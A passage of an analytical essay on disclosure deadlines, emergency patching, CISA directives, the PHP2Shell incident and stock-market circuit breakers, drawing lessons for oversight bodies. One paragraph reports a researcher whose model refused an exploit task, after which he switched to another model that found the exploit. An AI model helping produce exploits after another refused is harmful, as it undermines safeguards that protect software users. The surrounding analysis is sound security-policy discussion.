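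Rediscovery also tends to happen early. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report, so even a fix on day 30 would have come too late for most of them. The formula's constant rate doesn't reflect this pattern. People who use similar tools tend to find the same things at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

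AI models may strengthen this effect, because many people now run the same few models on the same code. In 2026 two security firms, Calif and Wiz, independently found the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Zorz, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, and Silvanovich also describes a growing risk that several parties will find the same bug. Neither gives a number, so nobody outside these teams can tell whether 20% a month is too high or too low.

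### The new deadlines of November 2026

Project Zero announced a policy called "Full X" on 13 November 2026. The team will publish each flaw X days after reporting it, regardless of when the vendor fixes it, and will shorten X on dates it has already set. Anthropic announced its own changes three days later.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 90 days now; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise |
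| When details of a fixed flaw come out | At the deadline | 30 days after the patch (previously 45) |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions, publicly recorded | By agreement with the vendor, for flaws that take longer to fix |

For now, Project Zero's change mainly affects vendors that fix flaws late. A vendor that releases a patch on day 47 now has 43 days before the details appear, up from 30, while one that patches on day 90 has none. The grace period is also gone. The team tried almost the same rule in 2020 with little effect, but this time vendors also know that the deadline will soon be much shorter.

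Silvanovich defends dropping the 30 days for installing patches because she thinks they no longer protect anyone. She argues that attackers can use AI models to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so keeping the details secret gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic still withholds details for 30 days after a patch, which could help against slower or less skilled attackers. Silvanovich herself calls the assumption that attackers need no time imperfect.

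Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because someone else is no more likely to find a severe flaw than a minor one. Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws, presumably because an attacker who finds one can do more harm. Both points are sound, since the expected damage depends on both the chance of rediscovery and the harm that follows. But vendors can dispute a severity rating, and Project Zero loses little by ignoring severity because it doesn't report minor flaws.

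Project Zero still tracks fixes, but it no longer bases its decision about when to publish on whether a fix exists. Settling that question often took several rounds of discussion with the vendor, and it is getting harder as vendors try other remedies, such as temporarily switching off the faulty part of a program.

Vendors gave Project Zero three reasons to shorten its disclosure deadlines gradually. An immediate cut would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Vendors might also fix flaws with short deadlines before more dangerous ones that other people had reported. And a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying.

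Simple arithmetic supports the first of these. Suppose a vendor needs 60 days to produce a fix, regardless of pressure, and the chance of rediscovery is 20% a month. With a 90-day deadline, someone else has a 36% chance of finding the flaw before the fix is out. A 30-day deadline would give everyone the details for the last 30 of those 60 days, so the shorter deadline helps only if it makes the vendor faster.

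Project Zero used to play down the danger of publishing unfixed flaws. It argued that its reports usually described only part of an attack, and that anyone able to complete the attack could probably find other flaws. This argument is weaker now that AI models have cut the work of turning a published flaw into an exploit. So although AI has made secrecy less reliable, it has also made publishing a flaw without a fix more dangerous.

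### When a rumour is enough

Even a short embargo depends on keeping the flaw secret while the vendor works on a fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, found in August 2026 that this was getting harder. About ten minutes after a fix was posted for public discussion, his website began receiving probes for the flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports him saying that probes normally took a few days to arrive, which made it reasonable to release a patch within a week or two.

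Madhavapeddy then tested how little information an AI agent needed. His own agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). One model, Claude Fable, refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. He concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they respond to security problems. This is only one case, and the probes came after the fix was public, but his test suggests that an attacker could have started even earlier.

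Since July 2025, Project Zero has also named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. It argued that this is of little use to attackers because all complex software has flaws. That is probably still true for a very large product, but for a small one, the name might be much of the hint an AI agent needs to find the flaw.

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a plan for critical flaws in widely used software that involves telling many more people before a fix comes out. As Zorz describes it, the plan has five stages:

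1. The maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies and security vendors, get advance notice.
3. Government agencies join the response.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers inform a wider circle of distributors, providers and operators.
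5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and continue to help operators install it.

Which organisations hear about a flaw early depends on how they protect others, how long they need to act, and whether they can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. The participants reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers start to use it, if a public patch reveals it, or if work on the fix stalls.

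Each additional participant could leak the details of a flaw. By default, Project Zero doesn't share its reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. OpenAI accepts that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and it has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh early warning against that risk. Its plan makes most sense for a flaw in software that thousands of other products contain, where a patch from the original maintainers protects few people until others have adapted and installed it. Telling others is much less useful when the flaw is in a single company's product.

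### Maintainers with too many reports

Shorter deadlines are hardest on volunteers, who maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month in 2026, roughly 240 times the old rate. About three-quarters of these newer reports contained something that needed attention, unlike many of those that overwhelmed Google's reviewers. Willison reports that Craig-Wood used AI tools to sort them and draft fixes, but the reports still took up a huge amount of his time.

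A deadline doesn't increase the number of reports a volunteer can handle, so a volunteer with more valid reports than time will handle some of them late. PHP's maintainers took four weeks to acknowledge the flaws that Wiz reported in August 2026, and 58 days to release a fix, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). A 30-day deadline would have expired two days after the acknowledgement.

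One reply is that attackers won't wait for maintainers to catch up. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Shephard (2026) argues that old projects contain many flaws that no longer take deep knowledge to find. He wants shorter exposure windows and more effort to remove risky patterns from code before anyone exploits them. This is a good argument for urgency, but volunteer maintainers still have no more time to do the work.

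A better reply is that finders can do more of the work. Anthropic says it includes guidance with each report and, where possible, a patch or a temporary remedy. It also agrees on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and it does not apply its deadlines to AI findings that no person has reviewed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers help with fixes and check AI findings before maintainers see them. These measures should spare maintainers much of the sorting. But someone who understands the software still has to decide whether a proposed fix is safe, and finders who send careless reports don't have to follow either company's example.

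*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who thinks private arrangements are not enough. She calls for governments, vendors and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate repairs, and for sustained investment in automating them. Her proposal addresses capacity directly, but it would take far longer to set up than any of the new deadlines allow.

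### Deadlines for oversight bodies

Project Zero's deadlines have force because the team already has the details of the vulnerability and can publish them without anyone's consent. Many oversight bodies can't impose reporting duties by law, as a regulator can, so they need another consequence that they can impose on their own when a deadline passes. An internal review board, for example, could decide in advance that a temporary restriction takes effect on day 14 unless it has finished its review by then.

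The body also has to keep to its own deadline. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, contrary to its policy, it had not published some high-severity and critical flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier. It gave the maintainers another 30 days. This may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors who expect extensions have less reason to hurry. Outsiders can more easily check whether Project Zero meets its deadlines, because it publishes the date of each report.

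Announcing when a change will take effect also helps. Willis's plan to shorten the deadlines in 2022 had no fixed schedule and did not lead to shorter deadlines. The 2026 plan gives vendors less than three months to prepare for a 60-day deadline and more than a year to prepare for a 30-day one. An oversight body that expects attacks to speed up could publish a similar timetable for its own decisions and use the time to hire staff or drop unnecessary steps.

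Negotiating cases individually takes a lot of work when there are many of them. Project Zero could discuss extensions when it had few flaws to report, but after AI models multiplied the number it found, Silvanovich writes, the discussions were "quickly becoming unmanageable". A fixed rule lets both the team and the vendors automate their part. But the team will sometimes publish a flaw a day or two before the patch is due, which the old grace period was meant to prevent.

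A fixed rule therefore needs narrow exceptions. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows one only if publication would probably cause very large-scale harm and a delay would help to prevent it. The team has made exceptions five times in 12 years, covering ten of the roughly 2,100 cases it had handled by mid-2025. It waited 216 days to disclose Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that affected most of the world's computers. It publicly lists each exception with the number of days it waited, so a vendor that asks for more time can see how rarely the team has agreed.

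## What does emergency patching teach about acting before full review?

A disclosure deadline can get a vendor to write a fix, but the fix protects only users who have installed it. Installing it immediately is also risky, because a rushed fix may break the system. Organisations that handle this well decide in advance which few facts make a case urgent. They also prepare measures they can easily undo, so the full review can wait until the danger has passed.

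### The race after a fix comes out

Once a patch is released, attackers can use it to find the flaw. The time they need to build an exploit is called the patch-to-exploit time, and users who take longer than that to install the patch are exposed.

A case from July 2026 came close to Silvanovich's assumption that attackers need no time at all. WordPress, a program that runs many websites, released an urgent fix on Friday 17 July. According to CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week*, the security company VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen different demonstrations of an exploit by Sunday and confirmed real attacks by Monday. A company that waited for its staff to return from the weekend before installing the fix was therefore patching after attacks had begun.

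Users, meanwhile, are getting slower to fix flaws. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, cites Verizon's 2026 data breach report in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). The figures cover the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a US government list of flaws that attackers have already used. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Because so few were fully fixed, the median presumably leaves out unfinished cases, so the typical delay is probably longer.

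Suppose attackers start using a flaw three days after a patch is released. An organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch is exposed for 40 days, and one that takes three days isn't exposed at all. If attackers start on the day of release instead, the slow organisation's exposure rises only from 40 days to 43, while the fast one's rises from zero to three. Faster attackers therefore do the most harm to organisations that used to patch in time. Slow organisations would gain far more from patching faster than from any delay in the attacks.

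### How long to wait before installing

*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie et al., 2002) examines when a system administrator should install a security patch. The risk of a faulty patch falls over time as other users find the fault and the vendor corrects it, while the risk of an attack grows. Based on data on patches of the time, the paper concludes that good times to install were about 10 and 30 days after release.

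A simple version of the problem adds up the two costs of waiting *t* days:

expected cost = *K* × exp(−*t* ÷ *s*) + *a* × *t*

Here *K* is the expected cost of a bad patch for someone who installs it on the first day, and *s* is the number of days in which that cost falls to about 37% of its starting value. The expected cost of attacks is *a* per day. Waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as it lowers the first cost by more than *a*, and the two effects balance at

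best wait = *s* × ln(*K* ÷ (*s* × *a*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is negative, the administrator should install the patch at once.

With *s* = 10, *K* = 100 and attacks that cost 1 a day, the best wait is 23 days, for a total expected cost of 33, compared with 100 for installing immediately. If attacks cost 10 a day instead, it is best to install immediately, and waiting 23 days would raise the expected cost to 240. Each doubling of the attack cost shortens the best wait by about a week.

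The formula assumes that attacks start on the day the patch comes out and continue at a steady rate. This assumption was inaccurate when exploits took weeks to appear, but it has become more accurate. AI has also made the early days after a patch's release more dangerous, which is a reason to shorten the wait before installing it.

Making patches easier to undo has a similar effect. If the administrator can reverse a bad patch within minutes, so that *K* drops from 100 to 10, the best wait is zero even when attacks cost only 1 a day. The total cost is then 10, less than a third of the careful administrator's total with a 23-day wait.

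Nobody knows *K* or *a* precisely on the day a patch comes out, but small errors add little to the total loss. An administrator who estimates the loss from attacks at 2 a day when it is really 1 will wait 16 days instead of 23, and the total loss will be only about 9% above the minimum. A tenfold error adds much more, as the figure of 240 shows. So quick triage that gets the rough size of the danger right is nearly as good as a detailed study, and it is available on the first day.

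The calculation is also weak because it considers only one administrator at a time. If all of them wait 23 days, nobody finds the faults, and the patch is as risky on day 23 as on day one. Someone has to install the patch first, and it is better for the vendor to choose who.

### CISA's directives

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order most civilian federal agencies to fix security flaws, and it has changed how it prioritizes those flaws since 2019. Binding Operational Directive 19-02 gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones in systems that anyone could reach from the internet. Severity measures how much harm an attack could do, but attackers never exploit most of the flaws rated severe.

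Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, set up the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and required agencies to fix everything in it. They generally had 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones. This focused their effort on flaws that attackers had already used, but the deadline for a flaw was the same whether it was on a public website or an isolated internal machine.

In June 2026, soon after an executive order on AI, CISA replaced both with directive 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

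1. Can people outside the agency reach the affected system?
2. Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does a successful attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

Each question has two possible answers, and the directive sets a deadline for each of the 16 combinations. Some examples from Tenable's summary show the range of deadlines.

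| Known exploited? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every vulnerability that has an identifying number in the public catalogue. An agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed, and can then look up the deadline without calling a meeting. For the 10,740 vulnerabilities disclosed in August 2026, CISA would have had to give about 32,000 answers. A hundred agencies answering the same questions separately would have had to give more than three million.

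The officials who wrote the table deliberated once, before they knew which flaws would turn up, and also decided what could wait. When CISA tried the method at one large agency, only 1% of cases had a three-day deadline, and more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade. Directive 22-01 had no category for cases that could wait that long. Being allowed to postpone the harmless cases gives staff time to meet a three-day deadline on the dangerous ones.

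Deadlines also change with circumstances. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, an agency that takes a system off the internet may get a longer deadline, so a quick temporary step can give it more time for a proper fix. If CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue, the deadline gets shorter at once. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have used it, which is late when they can attack on the day a patch is released. The three-day deadline in the table's second row partly makes up for this because it applies before any known attack.

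FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, has a stricter rule for uncertain cases. It tells providers to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise (FedRAMP, 2026). This is a sensible default while AI models keep improving, because an exploit that seemed hard to automate in spring may be easy by autumn, and nobody has time to reassess every old flaw.

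Even with this directive, CISA took nearly six months to bring a three-day deadline into force. Agencies had until 7 August to update their policies, and the new deadlines apply only from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP brought its own compulsory date forward from June 2027 to the same day. Cloud providers that need longer can work under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose their certification.

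The older Directive 22-01 made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. Verizon's median of 43 days covers organisations in general, but it suggests that many agencies will struggle to patch within three. Agencies also need an up-to-date list of every system that outsiders can reach, because a system's deadline changes when its exposure does. Tenable doubts that analysts can keep up with this by hand. It sells software for this work, but its doubt seems reasonable for an agency with thousands of machines.

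### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, tested how well much of the web could respond to an emergency. About 70% of websites run on PHP, and the flaws could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in.

An outside audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that every available fix had a drawback. Some would have broken existing programs or created new ways to crash a server, and others needed changes to many extensions that outside developers maintained. PHP's security team worked by consensus and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". The few people who understood that part of the code well enough to help had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

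Waiting to fix the PHP flaw was defensible at first because nobody knew how to turn it into a serious attack. The expected harm from attacks was close to zero, while a bad fix could do a lot of harm. In August 2026 researchers using AI models found such an attack, which made waiting riskier than patching. PHP's maintainers then prepared fixes in private and arranged for the biggest web hosts to get them before the public release on 21 October.

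*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected reports from the companies involved as events unfolded. The first sign of an attack came on 17 October, four days before the patch, when someone with a hidden address tried the exploit on a decoy server that Amazon runs to observe attackers. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

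The emergency PHP patches were due at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but word of the flaws had spread before then. Amazon had detected the first of several demonstration exploits by 02:00 that day, and attempts on its decoys continued until 08:00. Chainguard, a supplier of software packages, had shipped the fixes to its customers early, and the PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo, according to Gooding (2026) in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*.

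Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fix early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision. Amazon's observations make Lorenc's concern look more reasonable, but they don't settle the dispute. A supplier that ships a fix early protects its own customers but puts everyone else at risk, because attackers can study the fix. That is a good reason to let one coordinator decide when an embargo ends, and to agree beforehand on what evidence of attacks would end it.

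Hundreds of sites went offline that Wednesday while companies and governments waited for the fixes or installed them. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among them. Many operators were badly prepared. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. Web hosts could patch much faster on behalf of thousands of customers, and one host, DreamHost, soon reported that it had patched its whole network.

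Some operators looked for a temporary fix. Vincent Schmalbach, a developer, published two settings changes that he thought would lower the risk for a few hours, and said they were unofficial. When someone else suggested that one such change might be enough, Gina Peter Banyard, who works on PHP itself, answered that only a patch or upgrade would do. She knew about the flaws but couldn't explain her answer without revealing them. An embargo makes interim measures harder to check, because the people who know whether they work can't discuss them in public.

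On 23 October PHP's maintainers warned of another way to run code on a server. It affected only applications with an unusual configuration, and they thought an attack unlikely. This time they issued no emergency fix and only advised users to switch off a feature, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The worldwide alarm two days earlier could easily have led them to treat every new flaw as an emergency.

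That same day, attackers were probing widely but nobody had yet confirmed a break-in, according to *PHP exploitation moves at slower-than-expected pace, but millions remain at risk* (Jones, 2026). The first confirmed break-in was on 24 October, on a decoy server run by Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity. A three-day deadline counted from the patch's release would have ended that day.

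On 25 October, researchers at the security company Dream found traces of what looked like a Chinese campaign that had used AI and taken full control of 25 servers. Some of these were in a network with ties to the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 firewalls rather than 25 servers, with targets in four countries. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw, which suggests more skill and effort than most criminals would have applied.

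The feared wave of mass attacks did not come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this partly to early patches for large hosts and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The attack also seems to have worked badly on servers handling many requests at once. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the whole response had been an overreaction.

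We can't judge whether closing was worthwhile from the small number of victims, because operators had to decide before anyone knew how hard the attack would be. Suppose a break-in would harm a site as much as 500 hours offline. Closing for five hours is then worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a break-in is more than 1%. On the morning of 21 October, with exploits circulating and no public fix, 1% was a plausible estimate for an attractive target. It was probably too high for a small site with nothing to steal, and a service that people urgently needed that day would also have had to consider the harm of closing. Any of them could reopen within hours if it had been too cautious, but the theft of a database can't be undone.

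### Measures short of a patch

Closing a whole site is a crude remedy. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), a guide published two weeks before the PHP release, describes more precise remedies that large vendors already use. It also explains why ordinary patches are slow even when urgent. Engineers can usually confirm the flaw and write a fix quickly, but most of the delay comes from testing the fix and delivering it to users.

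Several things can slow the delivery of a patch. Many devices check for updates only at fixed intervals, so a patch may have to wait for the next check. Some patches need a restart, which users put off. A vendor that updates everyone at once may overload its servers. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company has begun using AI models to find, sort and fix flaws in its Chrome browser. That should speed up routine patches, but it will probably help less in an emergency, when those steps are already fast.

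Vendors can get around these bottlenecks with a feature flag, a switch in a program that they can change from their own servers. In 2019 Apple used one to turn off group calls in FaceTime after people discovered that callers could secretly listen in. The switch contains very little data, so it reaches users much faster than a new version of the program. The vendor can also test the program with the feature off long before any emergency. Several vendors have switches for the components that decode sound and video, and can move users to a different decoder if attackers start exploiting one.

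Meta has gone further with its video-calling software, shipping two versions of the same library inside one program so that it can switch users back to the older version if the new one causes problems. Silvanovich suggests that a vendor could instead include two different libraries that do the same job. If one turned out to have a serious flaw, the vendor could switch to the other, and users would lose nothing. This requires extra testing, but engineers can do it in advance and without time pressure.

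Engineers can use a switch only where someone thought to build one. They also can't test every combination of settings, since ten on/off switches already allow 1,024. Someone still has to finish the real fix, as with any interim measure. FedRAMP sometimes accepts interim measures, so a cloud provider may not need a full fix if it has made the flaw impossible to reach from the internet or to attack automatically. This is practical, but a provider with many other problems may leave the temporary measure in place for years.

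Oversight bodies could borrow the idea of testing emergency measures before they are needed. For example, before a developer connects an AI model to email or the web, a reviewer could ask whether the developer can cut that connection without cutting others, and what else would stop working. These questions are much easier to answer before an attack than during one.

### CrowdStrike and staged rollout

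On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file to help its software recognise new methods of attack. Microsoft estimated that an error in the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of the total, but it included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which prevented further crashes. Many of the machines that had already crashed couldn't start normally to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

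CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent files of this kind to everyone at once because customers wanted protection from new attacks as soon as possible. Its automatic check had approved the file because of a bug in the check. The company later promised to release such files in stages too, and to give customers more control over when they arrive.

In a staged rollout, the vendor sends an update to a small group first and watches for trouble before continuing. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that failed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Even in an emergency, there is usually time for an hour's trial on a few machines. In the earlier example, at the higher attack cost of 10 a day, an hour's pause costs about 0.4, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of a bad patch, which was 100, by more than 0.4%.

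Staging catches a crash within minutes, but a filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate question in a thousand could pass a short trial unnoticed. Releasing a fix to some users first also lets attackers study it while most users are still without it. And a vendor can undo a mistake only if the affected machines still work well enough to receive the correction. The worst outcome of poor testing, according to Silvanovich, is an update that leaves a device unable to function or accept another update. Emergency measures should therefore be described as reversible only after someone has tested reversing them.

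Bad updates also do lasting harm, because users who lose a feature after one security update are less likely to install the next. Similarly, if an oversight body often restricted products on weak evidence, developers would probably start to delay or dispute its orders.

### Reviewing afterwards

Acting first leaves several questions open, most urgently whether the attackers got in before the fix. A patch closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder. Directive 26-04 therefore requires agencies to check for intruders when a known exploited flaw gives total control of a system, a check the older directive did not require. *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) similarly advises organisations that run PHP to confirm that the patch is in place, check the configuration and investigate earlier attempts before closing the case.

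CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases, as Inside Privacy summarises it, sets a timetable that starts when a flaw enters the catalogue. Agencies should decide within two hours whether the case needs an investigation. They have the first day to collect evidence, install the patch and start isolating affected systems. On the second day they look for signs of unauthorised access, and by the end of the third they write a report with a timeline, technical findings and recommendations.

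Installing a patch may require restarting a computer, which erases any traces of an intruder that exist only in its memory. The guidance for agencies is therefore to save that evidence before patching, even though this delays the patch. A team that restarts everything in the first hour may never find out whether an intruder got in before the patch.

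## What do trading circuit breakers teach about automatic halts?

A vendor with a well-tested emergency switch still has to decide when to use it. Stock exchanges leave that decision to a rule that stops trading when prices fall far enough, before anyone has to find out why. The rule works fairly well because everyone can see the price and a short delay in trading does little harm. Attacks on AI models don't produce a similar number that everyone can see, so oversight bodies will probably get more use from the limits that brokers place on their own trading systems than from market-wide halts.

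### From Black Monday to the 7% rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Trading broke down in places as buyers disappeared and systems failed. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance". The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, quotes this passage and traces the halts that followed. The exchanges adopted the first halts in 1988 and have several times changed how far prices must fall to trigger one.

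| From | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 points (then 12%): one hour | 400 points (then 19%): two hours | None |
| 1997 | 350 points (then 5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (then 8.5%): one hour | None |
| 1998 | 10%: up to one hour | 20%: up to two hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

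The early rules halted trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger a halt. When this first happened, on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down only 4.54%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, found that it had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow lost another 200 points, and the market closed for the day. An oversight body that set a trigger at, say, 100 attack reports a week would have the same problem, because reports can multiply within months without a matching rise in danger.

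Today's trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. A computer receives the index's value every second and compares it with the previous day's close. If the index falls 7%, all US stock exchanges and share options markets stop for 15 minutes, which gives buyers time to learn what has happened and decide what they would pay. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the close. Futures exchanges have their own price limits, which Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) also traces to October 1987.

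One company's shares can collapse while the index barely moves, so a separate rule covers individual shares. It forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* puts the band at 5% either way for large companies and some heavily traded funds, and 10% for the rest. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an SEC page for investors, adds that the bands double for many shares in the last 25 minutes of the day.

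### Five seconds in May 2010

The bands for single shares exist because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. It was most visible at first in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and trades on a CME Group exchange in Chicago. Most of the figures below come from the *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), which CME's executive chairman gave to a Senate subcommittee two weeks after the crash.

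| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | With the market already falling, a fund manager's automated program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:45:27 | The E-mini trades just under 1,070 |
| 2:45:28 | It reaches 1,056, and CME's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at 1,056.75 |
| 2:46:10 | The New York Stock Exchange slows its own trading in Accenture, a consulting company |
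| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares sell for one cent on another exchange |
| About 2:48:30 | The E-mini is back at 1,097 |

Stop orders drove the last part of the fall. A stop order tells the exchange to sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, so one sale can set off the next. In about half a second, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the E-mini down by 12.75 points, or 1.2%. CME's software, which pauses trading when stop orders would move the price by more than six points, then stopped matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Buyers came in, and within three minutes of reopening the price had risen almost 4%.

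CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own software, and bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. Individual stocks are a rough comparison. They had no pause that applied on every exchange, and some kept falling for another two minutes. But fewer people trade them, so they would probably have recovered more slowly even with a pause.

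The software stopped the fall without identifying its cause, which people disputed for years. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, put much of the blame on the 75,000-contract sale. CME replied that this seller had made less than 5% of the sales in the final three and a half minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In 2015 US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to have filled.

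The market-wide halts of the time did not take effect because the Dow fell only about 9%, just short of the 10% trigger. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

Regulators then acted before they had finished investigating. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the commission approved a pilot scheme to pause trading in single shares in June 2010, a month after the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings to 30 September and the recommendations to the following February. The SEC approved the more refined price bands in May 2012. The pilot was a good interim measure because it gave single shares some protection during the two years that the permanent rule took.

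### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A halt triggered by prices can't detect that a firm's own software is ruining it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software nearly ruined Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US stocks. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm says Knight had installed new software over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened, that server ran old code that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes and needed a rescue within days.

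Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as alarms. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old code there too and increased the losses. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders.

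The SEC had already adopted a rule against such accidents, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have systems that check every order before sending it, and block those that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes in price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them each year. Knight's chief executive had this duty, but the limit was still disconnected. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

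European law goes further on the emergency switch. Since January 2018, rules under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders on every exchange. Firms must also cap the size of orders and the number of messages their systems send. A tested kill function would have spared Knight's engineers from having to improvise a remedy while the firm lost money every second.

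### Halts that failed or came too often

On 24 August 2015, after Asian markets fell overnight, the rule for single shares produced more than 1,200 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves against losses. They withdrew, and the funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off more pauses, including in some funds that had already paused and reopened. Exchanges later standardised how they reopen a share after a pause, which Eric Pollackov considers progress.

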